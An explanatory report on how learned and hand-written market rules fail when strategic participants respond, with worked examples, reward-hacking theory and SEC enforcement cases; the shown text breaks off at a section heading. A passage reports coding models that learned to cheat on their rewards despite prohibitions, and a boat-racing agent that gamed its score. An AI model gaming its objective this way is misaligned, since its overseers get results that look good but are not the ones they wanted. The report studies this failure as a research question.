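# Specification risks when learning systems set rules for strategic human participants

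## How a learned rule can go wrong when people respond to it

Computer systems now choose some of the rules under which people trade, work and pay. A system at a stock exchange may set how long certain orders must wait before they can trade. Others set auction prices or ride fares, and researchers have trained systems to write tax schedules for simulated economies. People who face such a rule learn how it works, by study or experience, and then change their behavior to suit themselves. Specification risk is the risk that the rule will still score well on its own measure while failing to do what its designers intended.

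The *rule-setter* is the person, formula or learning system that picks the rule or its parameters. The *participants* are the people and firms who act under the rule and can change their behaviour in response. The *objective* is the quantity that designers tell the rule-setter to maximise. A *specification error* is a gap between what the designers want and what they have expressed, whether in the objective, in their assumptions about people or in the data the rule uses. *Gaming* is behaviour, lawful or not, that earns a rule's benefit without serving its purpose.

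Many of these systems use *reinforcement learning*, which is training by trial and error. The system tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and gradually favours the actions that raise the reward. Here the action is a rule, such as a waiting time or a tax rate, and the reward is the objective. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) distinguishes two sources of experience for these trials, simulators and fixed logs. A simulator lets engineers try any rule millions of times on artificial participants. A fixed log records only what people did under the rule then in force, not how they would respond to the different rule engineers want to evaluate. In both cases, training needs a *participant model* to stand in for people. With a log, this model often amounts to assuming that everyone will carry on as before.

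### A problem with two levels

Write r for the rule, b for what participants do, and U for the score that the objective gives to the pair. Participants choose their behaviour after they learn the rule. If b(r) is their best response, the behaviour that serves them best under r, then the rule-setter's problem is to

choose r to maximise U(r, b(r)).

The rule enters this expression twice, once directly and once through how people respond to it. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg, or leader–follower, game. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, describes its reinforcement-learning form as a nested loop in which, for each rule the outer loop proposes, an inner loop works out how the followers will behave before the outer loop computes a score.

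Optimising on a log is a different and much easier problem. The engineers take b₀, the behaviour on record under the old rule, and choose r to maximise U(r, b₀). Where everything varies smoothly, a line of calculus shows what they leave out:

dU/dr = ∂U/∂r + (∂U/∂b)(db/dr).

The term ∂U/∂r is the effect of a small change in the rule if nobody reacts. The product after it is the effect that runs through behaviour, and a calculation with b₀ held constant sets it to zero. (Machine-learning researchers study a close relative under the name *performative prediction*, where publishing a prediction changes the outcome it was meant to predict.)

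"Best response" is an idealisation, since real people react late, partly, or not at all. When their choices affect one another, b(r) has to be an equilibrium of the whole group. But the log-based calculation goes wrong whenever people react in a way that affects U. Their reaction can also benefit the rule-setter. In one small game that Garrido-Merchán computes, a leader who moves at the same time as the follower earns 2. The leader earns 3.5 by committing in advance to choose between two actions with equal probability, because the follower then does better with a different reply. This gain depends on the follower observing the commitment.

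### Ten traders and a surcharge

In a made-up example, ten traders each send an exchange 100 orders a month to buy or sell shares. Each order is worth more than $1 to its sender. The exchange wants to raise $200 a month from its heavy users, so it charges an extra $1 for every order an account sends above a monthly threshold. A system finds the highest threshold that would have raised $200 on last month's log. That threshold is 80, because each of the ten accounts sent 20 orders more than that.

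A trader who keeps one account pays $20 in surcharges. Opening a second account and splitting the orders into two lots of 50 avoids the surcharges and costs $5 a month in paperwork, none of which goes to the exchange. All ten traders split their orders, so the exchange collects nothing.

The exchange then updates the rule by retraining the system on a new log, which shows twenty accounts with 50 orders each. With a threshold of 40, ten orders per account are over the limit, and the system again predicts $200 in surcharges. A trader who keeps two accounts now owes $20, but can open a third for another $5, which reduces each account to 33 or 34 orders and eliminates the surcharge again.

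| Threshold | Accounts in the log | Predicted revenue | Accounts after the response | Actual revenue | Traders' monthly spending on extra accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10, with 100 orders each | $200 | 20, with 50 orders each | $0 | $50 |
| 40 | 20, with 50 orders each | $200 | 30, with 33 or 34 orders each | $0 | $100 |

The log was accurate and the arithmetic was right both times, but no log could contain the behaviour that a new threshold would cause. Retraining added data on how the traders had responded to the old threshold, and the calculation then treated that response as fixed, as it had their original habits.

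The result changes once the calculation includes the traders' response. If the threshold stays at 80 and the surcharge is s dollars, a trader with one account pays 20s, and splits once 20s exceeds $5. Revenue is therefore 200s for any surcharge up to 25 cents and zero above that, so this threshold can raise at most $50, provided that traders who are exactly indifferent don't split. Revenue is highest just before traders split, as in Garrido-Merchán's game, where the leader does best exactly at the follower's point of indifference. This makes it awkward to learn the best surcharge by small steps. If the exchange raised the surcharge one cent at a time, revenue would grow by $2 with each step and the log-based forecast would be exactly right, until the move from 25 to 26 cents cut revenue from $50 to zero.

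### Designing for self-interest

*Mechanism design*, a field of economics that Leonid Hurwicz began in 1960, studies how to choose rules on the assumption that people will use them for their own ends. It treats an institution as a game in which participants send messages, such as bids or votes, and a rule fixed in advance turns the messages into an outcome. The designer starts from the outcome she wants and works backwards to the rule. A rule is *incentive compatible* if each participant does best by telling the truth or acting as the designer intends.

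The standard example is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If a bidder values the item at $10 and the best rival bid is $7, an honest bid of $10 wins and leaves a gain of $3. A bid of $12 also wins at a price of $7, so exaggerating adds nothing, while a bid of $5 loses the auction and the $3 gain. If the item is worth only $5 to the bidder, a bid of $8 wins it at a loss of $2. Honesty is best whatever the rivals do, because the bid determines whether the bidder wins but not the price the bidder pays.

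The surcharge lacks that separation, because a trader can change the bill by opening more accounts. A flat fee of 20 cents on every order would raise the same $200 from the same 1,000 orders, and opening a second account would save nothing. But incentive compatibility often requires giving up another goal, and here the flat fee would charge light users, whom the exchange may have wanted to exempt.

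Sometimes no rule can avoid the losses that strategic behavior causes. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007), gives the example of Erika, who owns a piano, and Peter, who might buy it. Neither knows what the piano is worth to the other. Each names a price, and if Peter's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. If both named their true values, they would trade whenever Peter values the piano more. But Erika gains by naming a little more than her true value, and Peter by naming a little less. If both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and their prices are linear functions of those values, then in the best equilibrium they trade only when his value exceeds hers by at least a quarter. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism can capture every worthwhile trade here while leaving both sides free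 to walk away. A learned rule that falls short of the ideal may therefore be the best one available, and the fair comparison is with what other rules achieve once people have responded to them.

### Three specification errors

The surcharge can fail in several ways at once, and they need different repairs.

**The objective is a poor proxy for the purpose.** Suppose the exchange wanted to reduce heavy traffic but measured success by revenue. Ten traders who cut back to 80 orders would pay no surcharge, and neither would ten traders who split their accounts. Revenue would be zero in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish complete success from complete failure.

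The general form of the problem is *Goodhart's law*. Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a pattern found in past data tends to break down when the authorities start using it to steer the economy. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind the law, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had distinguished. In the regressional kind, the measure is an imperfect guide to the goal, as height is for choosing basketball players. In the extremal kind, hard optimisation pushes the measure into a range where its old correlation with the goal no longer holds. In the causal kind, the measure and the goal are correlated but neither causes the other, so changing the measure doesn't change the goal. The adversarial kind requires other people, who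 game the measure for their own ends.

Reinforcement learning researchers use the term *reward hacking* when an optimiser does well on a flawed objective and badly on the real one. In a well-known case, a program that learned a boat-racing game spun in circles collecting bonus items instead of finishing the course. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. A stand-in objective is hackable with respect to the true one if the two objectives rank some pair of policies, or ways of acting, in opposite order. Suppose a robot cleans a house for an owner who cares equally about the attic, bedroom and kitchen. If the reward counts only the attic, the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, but the owner would rather have the other two cleaned. If the reward counts the attic and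 bedroom, no two policies are ranked in opposite order, so leaving out the kitchen is harmless in this sense.

Harmless omissions are rare. Skalse and colleagues proved that over the set of all policies, including randomised ones, two objectives can be free of such reversals only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. As they acknowledge, this standard is severe, because a single pair of policies ranked in opposite order violates it, even if training would never come near that pair. They also proved that for a finite list of policies, a useful and safe stand-in objective always exists, apart from degenerate cases. This is less reassuring in practice than it sounds, because someone still has to find that objective.

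Telling the system what was really meant is also not enough. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports an experiment with four coding models. The instructions described three ways to cheat, with framings that ranged from requesting the cheats to forbidding them. Reinforcement learning produced reward hacking in all four models. Prohibitions delayed it and made it less common but did not prevent it.

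*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites Pan and colleagues' division of errors in objectives into three kinds. Misweighting errors give the right quantities the wrong weights, ontological errors use a different quantity to stand for the same idea, and errors of scope measure the right quantity over too little time or space. Using revenue as a stand-in for lighter traffic is an ontological error.

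**The participant model is wrong.** The exchange's system assumed that traders would keep one account each. The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, made the general argument in 1976, against the practice of testing government policies on large statistical models of the economy. The equations in those models, Lucas pointed out, summarise decisions that people made under past policies, and people decide differently when the policy changes. In symbols, the economy moves according to

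y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), ε(t)),

where y is the state of the economy, x the policy variables and other outside forces, ε chance, and θ the parameters that describe behaviour. Standard practice treated θ as a constant. Lucas made it depend on λ, the parameters of the policy rule itself, and θ(λ) plays the same part as b(r) above.

One of Lucas's examples is a temporary surcharge on income tax. Households base their spending on what they expect to earn over the long run, so a tax they know will soon end barely reduces it, and the share of take-home pay that they spend jumps at once. A model fitted to earlier years would predict too large a fall in consumption. This problem is known as the *Lucas critique*. It means that validating a rule on recent data isn't enough, because a model can forecast the next quarter very well and still be useless for comparing policies. Forecasters at the time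 kept their models accurate by repeatedly refitting them, the same practice as retraining a learned rule. Lucas attributed part of the drift in their estimates to people adapting.

It is unclear how often the critique matters in practice. Some econometricians have blamed most breakdowns of forecasting models on other shifts in the economy. Where people cannot react, or find it too much trouble, a rule fitted to a log may work well. For example, if a second account cost $25 a month, the threshold of 80 would have raised its $200.

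*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a formal counterpart of reward hacking for wrong models of the environment. Two models are exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The surcharge example contains such a pair. With the threshold at 80, the log-based model predicts revenue of $200 from a $1 surcharge and $50 from a 25-cent one, but with real traders the $1 surcharge raises $0 and the 25-cent one raises $50. The paper also finds that the conditions that guarantee a safe stand-in objective on a finite set of policies do not guarantee a safe stand-in model. Limiting a learning system to a few permitted rules is a sensible precaution, but it does not protect in general against misjudging how people will respond.

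**Participants can change the inputs.** The surcharge depends on orders per account, and traders can lower that number by splitting their orders across more accounts. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) classifies this kind of behaviour as adversarial Goodhart. Forecasting account-splitting more accurately would help the exchange choose a better threshold. Counting each trader's orders across all accounts would remove the opportunity, at least until traders began to register accounts under other names. Better knowledge of behaviour can therefore help correct a wrong model of participants, but when participants can change an input, the exchange needs a measurement that is harder to influence.

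### Two possible exploiters

Skalse and colleagues' examples of reward hacking include the spinning boat and universities that turned away their most qualified applicants to look selective and climb the rankings. The boat program exploited its own objective, whereas the universities were participants exploiting someone else's rule.

A learned rule is open to both, because the learning system is a follower to its designers and a leader to the participants. Training will find whatever raises the objective the designers wrote, and participants will find whatever benefits them under the rule the system chose. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* draws a similar line between losses that come from outside adversaries and losses that come from the optimiser itself. Suppose second accounts did not exist and the system were trained only to maximise revenue. It might drop the threshold to zero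 and raise the charge until traders were about to leave. No trader would have gamed the rule. The fault would lie in an objective that left out the traders' welfare, so closing loopholes in the fee schedule would not fix it.

Results can also be disappointing without anyone exploiting the rule, because the market changed or the rule was never very good. The evidence on learned rules therefore falls into three groups that deserve different weight: documented exploitation by real participants, exploitation that a proof or simulation shows to be possible, and underperformance without exploitation. A month of zero revenue could belong to the first group or the last, but a rise from ten accounts to twenty would show that it belonged to the first.

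### The stock-exchange terms

Some of the best-documented cases come from stock exchanges, and following them requires a few terms. The highest price any buyer is currently offering for a share is the *best bid*, and the lowest price any seller is asking is the *best offer*. If these are $10.00 and $10.04, the *midpoint* is $10.02, and a buyer and seller who trade at the midpoint each do 2 cents a share better than if they accepted the other side's posted price. A *resting order* is one that waits on the exchange for someone to trade against it. An *order type* is a set of instructions, defined in the exchange's rulebook, for holding, pricing and matching an order.

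Resting orders are risky because when news moves the price, a faster trader may trade against them before their owners can change or cancel them. Exchanges still want resting orders, since without them there is nothing to trade against. Many therefore pay the owner of a resting order a *rebate*, a fraction of a cent per share, when it trades, and charge a fee to the trader on the other side.

These prices are also inputs that traders can move. In the market just described, a new bid of $10.02 becomes the best bid and raises the midpoint to $10.03. This also shifts anything the exchange ties to the midpoint, including its own measures of how well a trade turned out. Most such bids are ordinary trading, but a bid posted only to shift the price, with no wish to buy, can count as illegal manipulation.

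The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires US exchanges to file proposed rule changes with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal market regulator, which publishes each proposal and invites comment. Many changes need SEC approval before they take effect, but others, including fee changes, can take effect on filing. This process leaves a public record of what an exchange said a rule was for and how critics expected traders to respond. The requirement also covers learned rules. Nasdaq had to file for Dynamic M-ELO, an order type that uses a reinforcement-learning system to adjust its waiting time.

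## Hand-written exchange rules that traders exploited

Traders were exploiting exchange rules long before any exchange trained a system to set them. Two cases from around 2010 are unusually well documented because the SEC investigated both and published long accounts of them. In the first, a company that ran two stock exchanges built an order type that kept some traders near the front of a queue while others lost their place. In the second, three men in Chicago kept privileges that exchanges reserve for small investors while their accounts sent thousands of orders a day. The accused settled both cases without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so the facts are the SEC's version and have not been tested at trial.

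### The ban on locked markets

US shares trade on many exchanges at once. In 2005 the SEC adopted Regulation NMS, a set of rules to link these markets. Its core is the *trade-through rule*, which requires trading venues to have procedures to prevent trades at a worse price than the best quotation on another exchange. The rule protects only quotations that traders can reach immediately and automatically. Opponents later used this condition against IEX, an exchange that delays incoming orders.

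A second provision concerns *locked* markets, in which the best bid equals the best offer, and *crossed* markets, in which the best bid is higher than the best offer. Exchanges must require their members to reasonably avoid displaying quotations that lock or cross a protected quotation. In *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026), the SEC recalled that it had hoped this ban would lead traders to accept the quotations already on display, which would deepen the market.

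Fees and rebates give traders a reason to lock a market. Suppose the best bid for a share is $7.99, another exchange is displaying an offer at $8.00, and a trader is willing to pay $8.00. She can accept the offer and pay a fee, which regulation capped at 0.3 cents a share. Or she can lock the market by displaying her own $8.00 bid on a different exchange, wait for a seller and collect a rebate. If the fee is at the cap and the rebate is 0.2 cents, buying through her own bid saves her half a cent a share, or $5 on 1,000 shares. That matters little to an individual investor but a great deal to a high-frequency trading firm, whose computers trade all day for tiny gains.

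Trading venues dealt with this through *price sliding*. Direct Edge ran two of these venues, EDGA and EDGX, which became registered exchanges in July 2010 and together handled a little over a tenth of US share trading. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2015) describes Direct Edge's original version. When a bid of $8.00 would have locked the market, Direct Edge displayed it at $7.99 and would fill it at no more than $7.99. Once the $8.00 offer on the other exchange had gone, Direct Edge moved the bid back up to $8.00 and gave it a new time stamp.

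The new time stamp was a drawback because it put the order at the back of the queue. Exchanges usually fill the order with the best price first and, among displayed orders at the same price, the earliest first. Buy orders at the back tend to fill only when many sellers arrive, which is often just before the price falls.

### How Hide Not Slide kept its place

In late 2008 a high-frequency firm, which the SEC calls Trading Firm A, began pressing Direct Edge for an alternative to sliding. The firm sought to earn rebates and the gap between bids and offers, and it complained that it lost its place in the queue when its orders slid. Sometimes it ended up paying the fee instead of earning the rebate. The firm said that other venues already offered something similar, and that the new order type would probably lead it to increase the orders it sent to Direct Edge from 4–5 million a day to 12–15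 million. Direct Edge introduced the order type in May 2009 under the name Hide Not Slide.

A Hide Not Slide bid of $8.00 also appeared at $7.99, so it complied with the ban. But Direct Edge ranked it at a hidden price of $8.00 and would fill it at that price. When the market allowed an $8.00 bid, Direct Edge displayed the order at $8.00 and kept its old time stamp.

Suppose Ana uses standard sliding and Ben uses Hide Not Slide. Both want to buy 100 shares at $8.00, and Ana is five seconds faster.

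| Time | Event | Ana's order (standard sliding) | Ben's order (Hide Not Slide) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Ana bids $8.00 | Appears at $7.99, can trade up to $7.99 | |
| 10:00:05 | Ben bids $8.00 | No change | Appears at $7.99, can trade up to $8.00 |
| 10:00:10 | The $8.00 offer elsewhere disappears | Moves to $8.00 with a time stamp of 10:00:10 | Appears at $8.00 with a time stamp of 10:00:05 |
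| 10:00:11 | Someone sells 100 shares at $8.00 | Still waiting | Buys the shares |

Ben's advantage is less arbitrary than it looks, because for five seconds anyone who came to Direct Edge to sell at $8.00 could have sold to him but not to Ana. Only he was exposed to that price, so he belonged ahead of her by the ordinary rules of priority. Ana's best complaint is that she had offered to pay $8.00 too, and Direct Edge had turned her order into a weaker one. If she had known about Hide Not Slide, she could have chosen it herself.

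The order type became more complicated as Direct Edge prepared to turn its platforms into exchanges. On EDGX, a hidden order to buy at $8.00 now ranked at the midpoint, $7.995, with discretion to trade up to $8.00. Direct Edge had planned to rank it behind another type of hidden order that traded only at the midpoint, but reversed the priority after Trading Firm A and a second high-frequency firm objected. The second firm also asked for an exception to the "post only" instruction, which tells an exchange not to fill an order if the trader would incur a fee for taking liquidity. EDGX agreed to ignore the instruction whenever the better price was worth more to the trader than the lost rebate. This also benefited EDGX, which could charge both sides of a midpoint trade instead of charging one and paying the other.

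At least one consequence seems to have surprised everyone. Suppose a seller was displaying an offer of $8.00 at EDGX when a post-only Hide Not Slide bid of $8.00 arrived. The two orders could not trade, because the bid would have taken liquidity, so the bid rested hidden. If a second seller then arrived at $8.00, EDGX matched the new offer with the hidden bid, and the first seller, who had offered the same price earlier, did not trade. Each instruction made sense by itself, but together they violated the exchange's own principle of first come, first served. Members complained, and Direct Edge changed the logic in September 2010.

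### Who knew how it worked

In May 2009 Direct Edge emailed all its subscribers to announce Hide Not Slide, explained that the order type preserved queue priority, and put the notice on its website. But the notice soon went out of date, and Direct Edge never sent all members a correction. It gave the full details to the two firms that had helped to shape the order type, to another high-frequency firm and to some others who asked. The technical manuals were incomplete and, for EDGX, partly wrong. The rulebooks, which the SEC had approved, did not mention Hide Not Slide and described a single sliding process when there were three. The third process moved an order down once and never moved it back.

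Default settings made this knowledge more valuable. When the exchanges opened in July 2010, an order that would lock the market received Hide Not Slide treatment unless its sender chose otherwise. In October Direct Edge changed the default to standard sliding, and a month later it changed EDGA's back. Before the October switch, staff noted that Direct Edge could lose substantial revenue if the main high-frequency firms failed to react, and they reminded those firms to mark their orders. EDGX members who had never heard of Hide Not Slide lost its benefits.

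The best-known critic was Haim Bodek, a former Goldman Sachs and UBS trader whose own firm, Trading Machines, had been losing money. Bodek concluded that special order types were part of the reason and took the matter to the SEC in 2011. The Wall Street Journal reported his allegations in 2012 and explained Hide Not Slide with what ThinkAdvisor's *'Hide Not Slide' Orders Were Slippery and Hidden* (2015) called "basically a graphic novel". The SEC's order documents the advantage but does not mention Bodek or estimate how much other traders lost.

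### What was wrong and what changed

The SEC wanted traders to accept offers that were already on display, but it misspecified the locked-market ban by applying it only to displayed prices. An exchange can display an order at one price and fill it at another. Ben's bid was displayed at $7.99, which the ban allowed, but anyone who wanted to sell to him could get $8.00.

Direct Edge was a participant under the SEC's rule and also set rules for its own traders. A learning system at an exchange would be in the same position. Direct Edge wanted more orders and more revenue, and a design that pleased its largest customers brought it both. The SEC cared about equal treatment of members, but equal treatment brought Direct Edge no orders.

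The SEC found that the exchanges had broken the law by failing to file accurate rules for their order types and failing to follow the rules they did file, rather than by locking markets. They had also violated a 2011 SEC order to stop violating the same two provisions. In January 2015 they agreed to a $14 million penalty and a censure. The SEC brought no charges in the 2015 order against the trading firms, which had asked for a favourable rule, received it and used it.

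The fix was mostly disclosure. In the summer of 2014 the exchanges filed rules that described how the order types actually worked, and the SEC approved them that autumn. The exchanges dropped one sliding process but kept Hide Not Slide and its queue advantage. Under the settlement, they also had to record who had asked for each new order type and why, forecast its use and market effect, and give all members the same information. For three years their chief executives had to certify that the rulebooks covered every order type.

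### The 2026 proposal to drop the ban

The SEC may now remove the rule that gave rise to sliding. On June 11, 2026, it proposed to rescind the trade-through rule and the restrictions on locked and crossed markets. Gillison (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Wall Street regulator proposes to scrap 'order protection rule'*, that the vote was unanimous. Only three of the commission's five seats were filled, all by Republicans. The chairman, Paul Atkins, had dissented when the SEC adopted Regulation NMS in 2005.

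In the SEC's view, the two rules have made trading more complicated and more expensive, and fast connections between markets have made the rules unnecessary. The trade-through rule was meant partly to encourage traders to display their orders. Yet at the median exchange, the share of stock volume that traded against hidden orders rose from 16.0% in early 2015 to 30.7% in the second quarter of 2025, and more than half the trading in Nasdaq-listed shares now takes place off the exchanges. These figures are evidence that the rule underperformed, but not that anyone exploited it. They also can't separate the rule's effect from the effects of two decades of change in technology and trading.

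Some critics say exchange operators responded strategically to the rule. Brokers have to take every exchange's best quotation into account, so even a small exchange can count on some business. Eight exchanges traded these shares in 2005, and by June 2026 there were 17, with three more approved. Several commenters told the SEC that the rule keeps open exchanges that would otherwise close, and that everyone else has to pay to connect to them.

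Others want to keep the rules. Haoxiang Zhu, a finance professor at MIT, supports the trade-through rule, for example. In September 2026, opponents were still urging the SEC not to weaken the national best bid and offer (Basar, 2026, *SEC Urged Not to Degrade NBBO*). *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026) reports that a senior SEC official expects the trade-through rule to end in the first quarter of 2027.

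Without the ban, Ana could display her $8.00 bid next to another exchange's $8.00 offer, if her own exchange allowed it. There would be little reason to slide the order or hide its real price. But she would still have a reason to wait, because as long as exchanges charge these fees and pay these rebates, a buyer and a seller who agree on $8.00 may both prefer to wait for a third party. A lower fee would reduce that incentive. In 2024 the SEC decided to cut the fee cap from 0.3 cents a share to 0.1, but the cut had not taken effect by June 2026.

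### The 390-order threshold

The second case comes from the options market. An option is a contract that gives its owner the right to buy or sell shares at a fixed price up to a certain date. Options exchanges want orders from ordinary investors, and some offer advantages to orders marked "customer". These orders trade ahead of professionals' orders at the same price, earn higher rebates and, with few exceptions, incur no transaction fees.

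The exchanges therefore count orders to tell ordinary investors from professionals. Anyone other than a broker-dealer who averages more than 390 orders a day in any month of a quarter is a "professional" for the whole of the next quarter. That limit is one order for every minute of the trading day. Orders count even if they never trade, and brokers must add up the orders from all accounts with the same owner. On paper, this last requirement had already closed the loophole that the traders in the surcharge example used when they split their orders between accounts.

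The SEC's *Order Making Findings and Imposing Remedial Sanctions and a Cease-and-Desist Order* (2016) explains how Behruz Afshar, his brother Shahryar and their friend Richard Kenny got around the threshold. Kenny was a broker at Lightspeed Trading, where the Afshars had an account in the name of a company called Fineline. In December 2010 the three formed a second company, Makino. They told Lightspeed that Behruz alone owned Fineline and Shahryar alone owned Makino. In reality Behruz managed the trading in both, and the three men divided the profits after paying the traders who worked through the accounts.

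Since a busy quarter affected an account's status only in the following quarter, two accounts were enough. The group traded through one while the other sat idle and regained its customer status, and then they swapped. The SEC's order gives the figures for two consecutive quarters:

| Month | Fineline's status | Fineline's orders per day | Makino's status | Makino's orders per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
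| October 2011 | Customer | 4,345 | Professional | 4 |
| November 2011 | Customer | 3,663 | Professional | 0.1 |
| December 2011 | Customer | 3,816 | Professional | 0 |
| January 2012 | Professional | 21 | Customer | 4,625 |
| February 2012 | Professional | 0.8 | Customer | 5,009 |
| March 2012 | Professional | 0.55 | Customer | 4,874 |

The active account sent between nine and thirteen times as many orders as the threshold allowed and had customer status in each of these months. The same timing trick can work against any rule that applies to each period separately, as when taxpayers shift income between periods.

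For each swap, the traders had to wind down their positions, get new log-ins and move their capital. On December 30, 2011, for example, Fineline withdrew $420,000 from its brokerage account. It sent $200,000 directly to Makino and the rest to a company that Kenny owned, which passed another $200,000 to Makino a few days later. Sending money through Kenny's company was meant to hide the connection between Fineline and Makino.

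According to the SEC, the group avoided more than $2 million in exchange fees over about two years. Its orders also went ahead of other professionals' orders at the same price, a harm that the SEC describes but does not quantify.

Counting orders was a reasonable way to identify professionals, and it would have caught this group every quarter if brokers had applied it to the real owners. It failed because Lightspeed, which had to add up orders by owner, relied on what its customers told it about ownership. The three men also broke the rule, whereas Trading Firm A had used an order type that its exchange offered. Kenny had read industry guidance that exchanges did not allow traders to avoid professional status by spreading their activity over several accounts.

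By late 2012 Behruz had tired of the swaps and planned another arrangement for January 2013. Each trader would set up a separate company and stay under the threshold, and Fineline would supply the capital and take a share of the gains without formally owning the accounts.

### Rebates from hidden orders

Customer status also made a second scheme profitable. Nasdaq OMX PHLX, an options exchange in Philadelphia, paid rebates on resting orders and charged a fee to traders who filled them. It also accepted *all-or-none* orders, which must trade in full or not at all and are hidden from other traders. Professionals paid a fee when they cancelled such orders, but customers did not, so the group could place them and cancel any that failed to trade at no charge.

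Kenny used this method, for example, to trade Ford options on October 15, 2012. The best bid was 7 cents and the best offer was 9 cents.

1. Between 9:52:50 and 9:52:54, Kenny placed twelve hidden all-or-none orders through Fineline, each to sell ten contracts at 8 cents.
2. He then used Makino to post a visible bid for one contract at 8 cents, which became the best bid in the market. It couldn't trade with his own hidden orders, because each of those required a buyer for all ten contracts.
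3. He cancelled the bid after three seconds, posted another one three minutes later and added six more hidden orders, for a total of 180 contracts.
4. Other traders saw the new best bid and joined it with bids of their own at 8 cents. Within 40 seconds they had bought all 180 contracts from Fineline.
5. Two seconds later Kenny cancelled the one-contract bid, and the best bid fell back to 7 cents.

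PHLX paid a rebate of 26 cents a contract, so Fineline earned 180 × $0.26 = $46.80. It also received $180 more than it would have by selling all 180 contracts at the standing bid of 7 cents. If someone had sold to the visible bid, Kenny would have spent only $8, since an option contract normally covers 100 shares. The group usually repeated the trick in the other direction to close its position, which could earn a second set of rebates. The SEC's total, which includes only the rebates, was more than $204,000 between May 2011 and December 2012, equal to the rebates from about 4,360 trades like the one in Ford.

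Kenny exploited Makino's classification as a professional that quarter. A professional's bid is filled after customers' bids at the same price, so the bait was less likely to trade. The SEC also suspected that Kenny used separate accounts to avoid appearing to trade with himself.

Some of the victims traded by algorithm. On October 31, 2012, an options trading firm's algorithm responded to a one-contract bid for General Electric options at 7 cents by bidding for 130 contracts at the same price. The firm stood to earn a rebate, but the bid traded at once with thirteen of Kenny's hidden orders and the firm paid the fee instead. One of its traders noticed the pattern, and within hours the firm reported it to PHLX as possible manipulation.

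PHLX wanted to pay people for giving others something to trade against, and it identified them by whose order arrived first. Arrival order was a poor proxy in this case. Kenny's sell orders arrived first, but nobody could see them, and he attracted the buyers with a bid he did not want anyone to accept. The exchange also used the best bid as an input, and a single contract could move it. The exchange's rules allowed traders to post hidden orders to earn rebates, but the false bids were a form of illegal manipulation known as *spoofing*.

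In March 2016 the Afshars and Kenny lost a motion to end the case early, and they settled that June. Together they agreed to give up about $1.57 million in gains and pay $325,000 in penalties, and the SEC barred Behruz and Kenny from the securities industry. The total of about $1.9 million is less than the $2.2 million or more in avoided fees and rebates, but the traders who worked through their accounts had kept half of their own net gains.

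PHLX had already ended the scheme in January 2013, when it stopped applying its system of fees and rebates to customer orders. "Bye bye AON fun," Behruz wrote, using the abbreviation for all-or-none. Because the change left no rebate to exploit, PHLX no longer had to work out which traders deserved one.

### Monthly reviews from July 2026

The quarterly timetable that made the account swaps convenient lasted much longer. Nasdaq's options exchanges began filing to replace it in April 2026, and Cboe followed for its four options exchanges. Since July 1, Cboe's *Amendment to Professional Designation* (2026) has required brokers to review their customers every month. Anyone who averages more than 390 orders a day in one calendar month is classed as a professional for the next month. PHLX scheduled the same change for the same date, according to PRIA's *Nasdaq PHLX Updates Pro Order Reviews*.

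The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe EDGX Exchange, Inc.; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2026), on the options market of the former Direct Edge exchange, explains that EDGX wants to stop high-volume traders from receiving benefits reserved for ordinary customers. Under the old timetable, a trader who first exceeded the threshold in January could keep customer status until early April. That status now ends in early February. EDGX expects the change to add little work for brokers because they already had to calculate daily averages.

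The change deals with slow reclassification, but it would not stop a group that lied about who owned its accounts. The group could trade through Fineline in January, Makino in February and Fineline again in March, and each account would still have had a quiet month before its turn. The group would have to swap accounts twelve times a year instead of four, which would give a broker more transfers to notice. The change also shortened the penalty for honest traders, who now spend one month as professionals after a busy month instead of three.

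EDGX already had another safeguard. If the exchange notices during a quarter that a customer has exceeded the threshold in any month, it must tell the broker, who then has five days to change the mark. Applying a check like that to Fineline's 91,250 orders from October 2011 would have ended its customer status in November, whatever the Afshars had told Lightspeed about who owned Makino. The Afshars would then have needed a new account every month or so, because Makino was still a professional until the end of the year.

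## IEX's price-prediction formula and the disputes over trading delays

People wrote the rules for Hide Not Slide and the 390-order limit by hand. IEX, which became a US stock exchange in 2016, took a step towards learned rules by fitting a statistical formula to market data. It printed the formula, with all its numbers, in its rulebook. The formula predicts when a share's price is about to move, and several of IEX's order types trade differently when it predicts a move.

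### A coil of cable

When the best bid for a share falls on one exchange, the news takes between 185 and 341 microseconds (millionths of a second) to reach the other exchanges' data centres in New Jersey. These figures come from the Eleventh Circuit's *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), one of two appeals court rulings on IEX's methods. In that time, a fast trader can legally sell to an out-of-date bid, hoping to buy the shares back for a cent less, a practice called *latency arbitrage*.

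The D.C. Circuit's *Citadel Securities LLC v. SEC* (2022) explains that IEX sends every incoming order through a 38-mile coil of cable, which delays it by about 350 microseconds. Price data from the other exchanges bypasses the coil, so IEX can learn of a price change and adjust resting orders while the order of a trader who wants to exploit them is still in the coil.

The owner of a resting order has to wait too, because a message to cancel or reprice it goes through the same coil, so the delay helps only if IEX adjusts the order itself. Peng, Guo and Meng built a statistical model of the system and concluded that the system needs both the delay and the prediction. In trading data from early 2017, they found that IEX was among the exchanges where resting orders in small and medium-sized companies were harmed least by badly timed trades.

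### The Crumbling Quote Indicator

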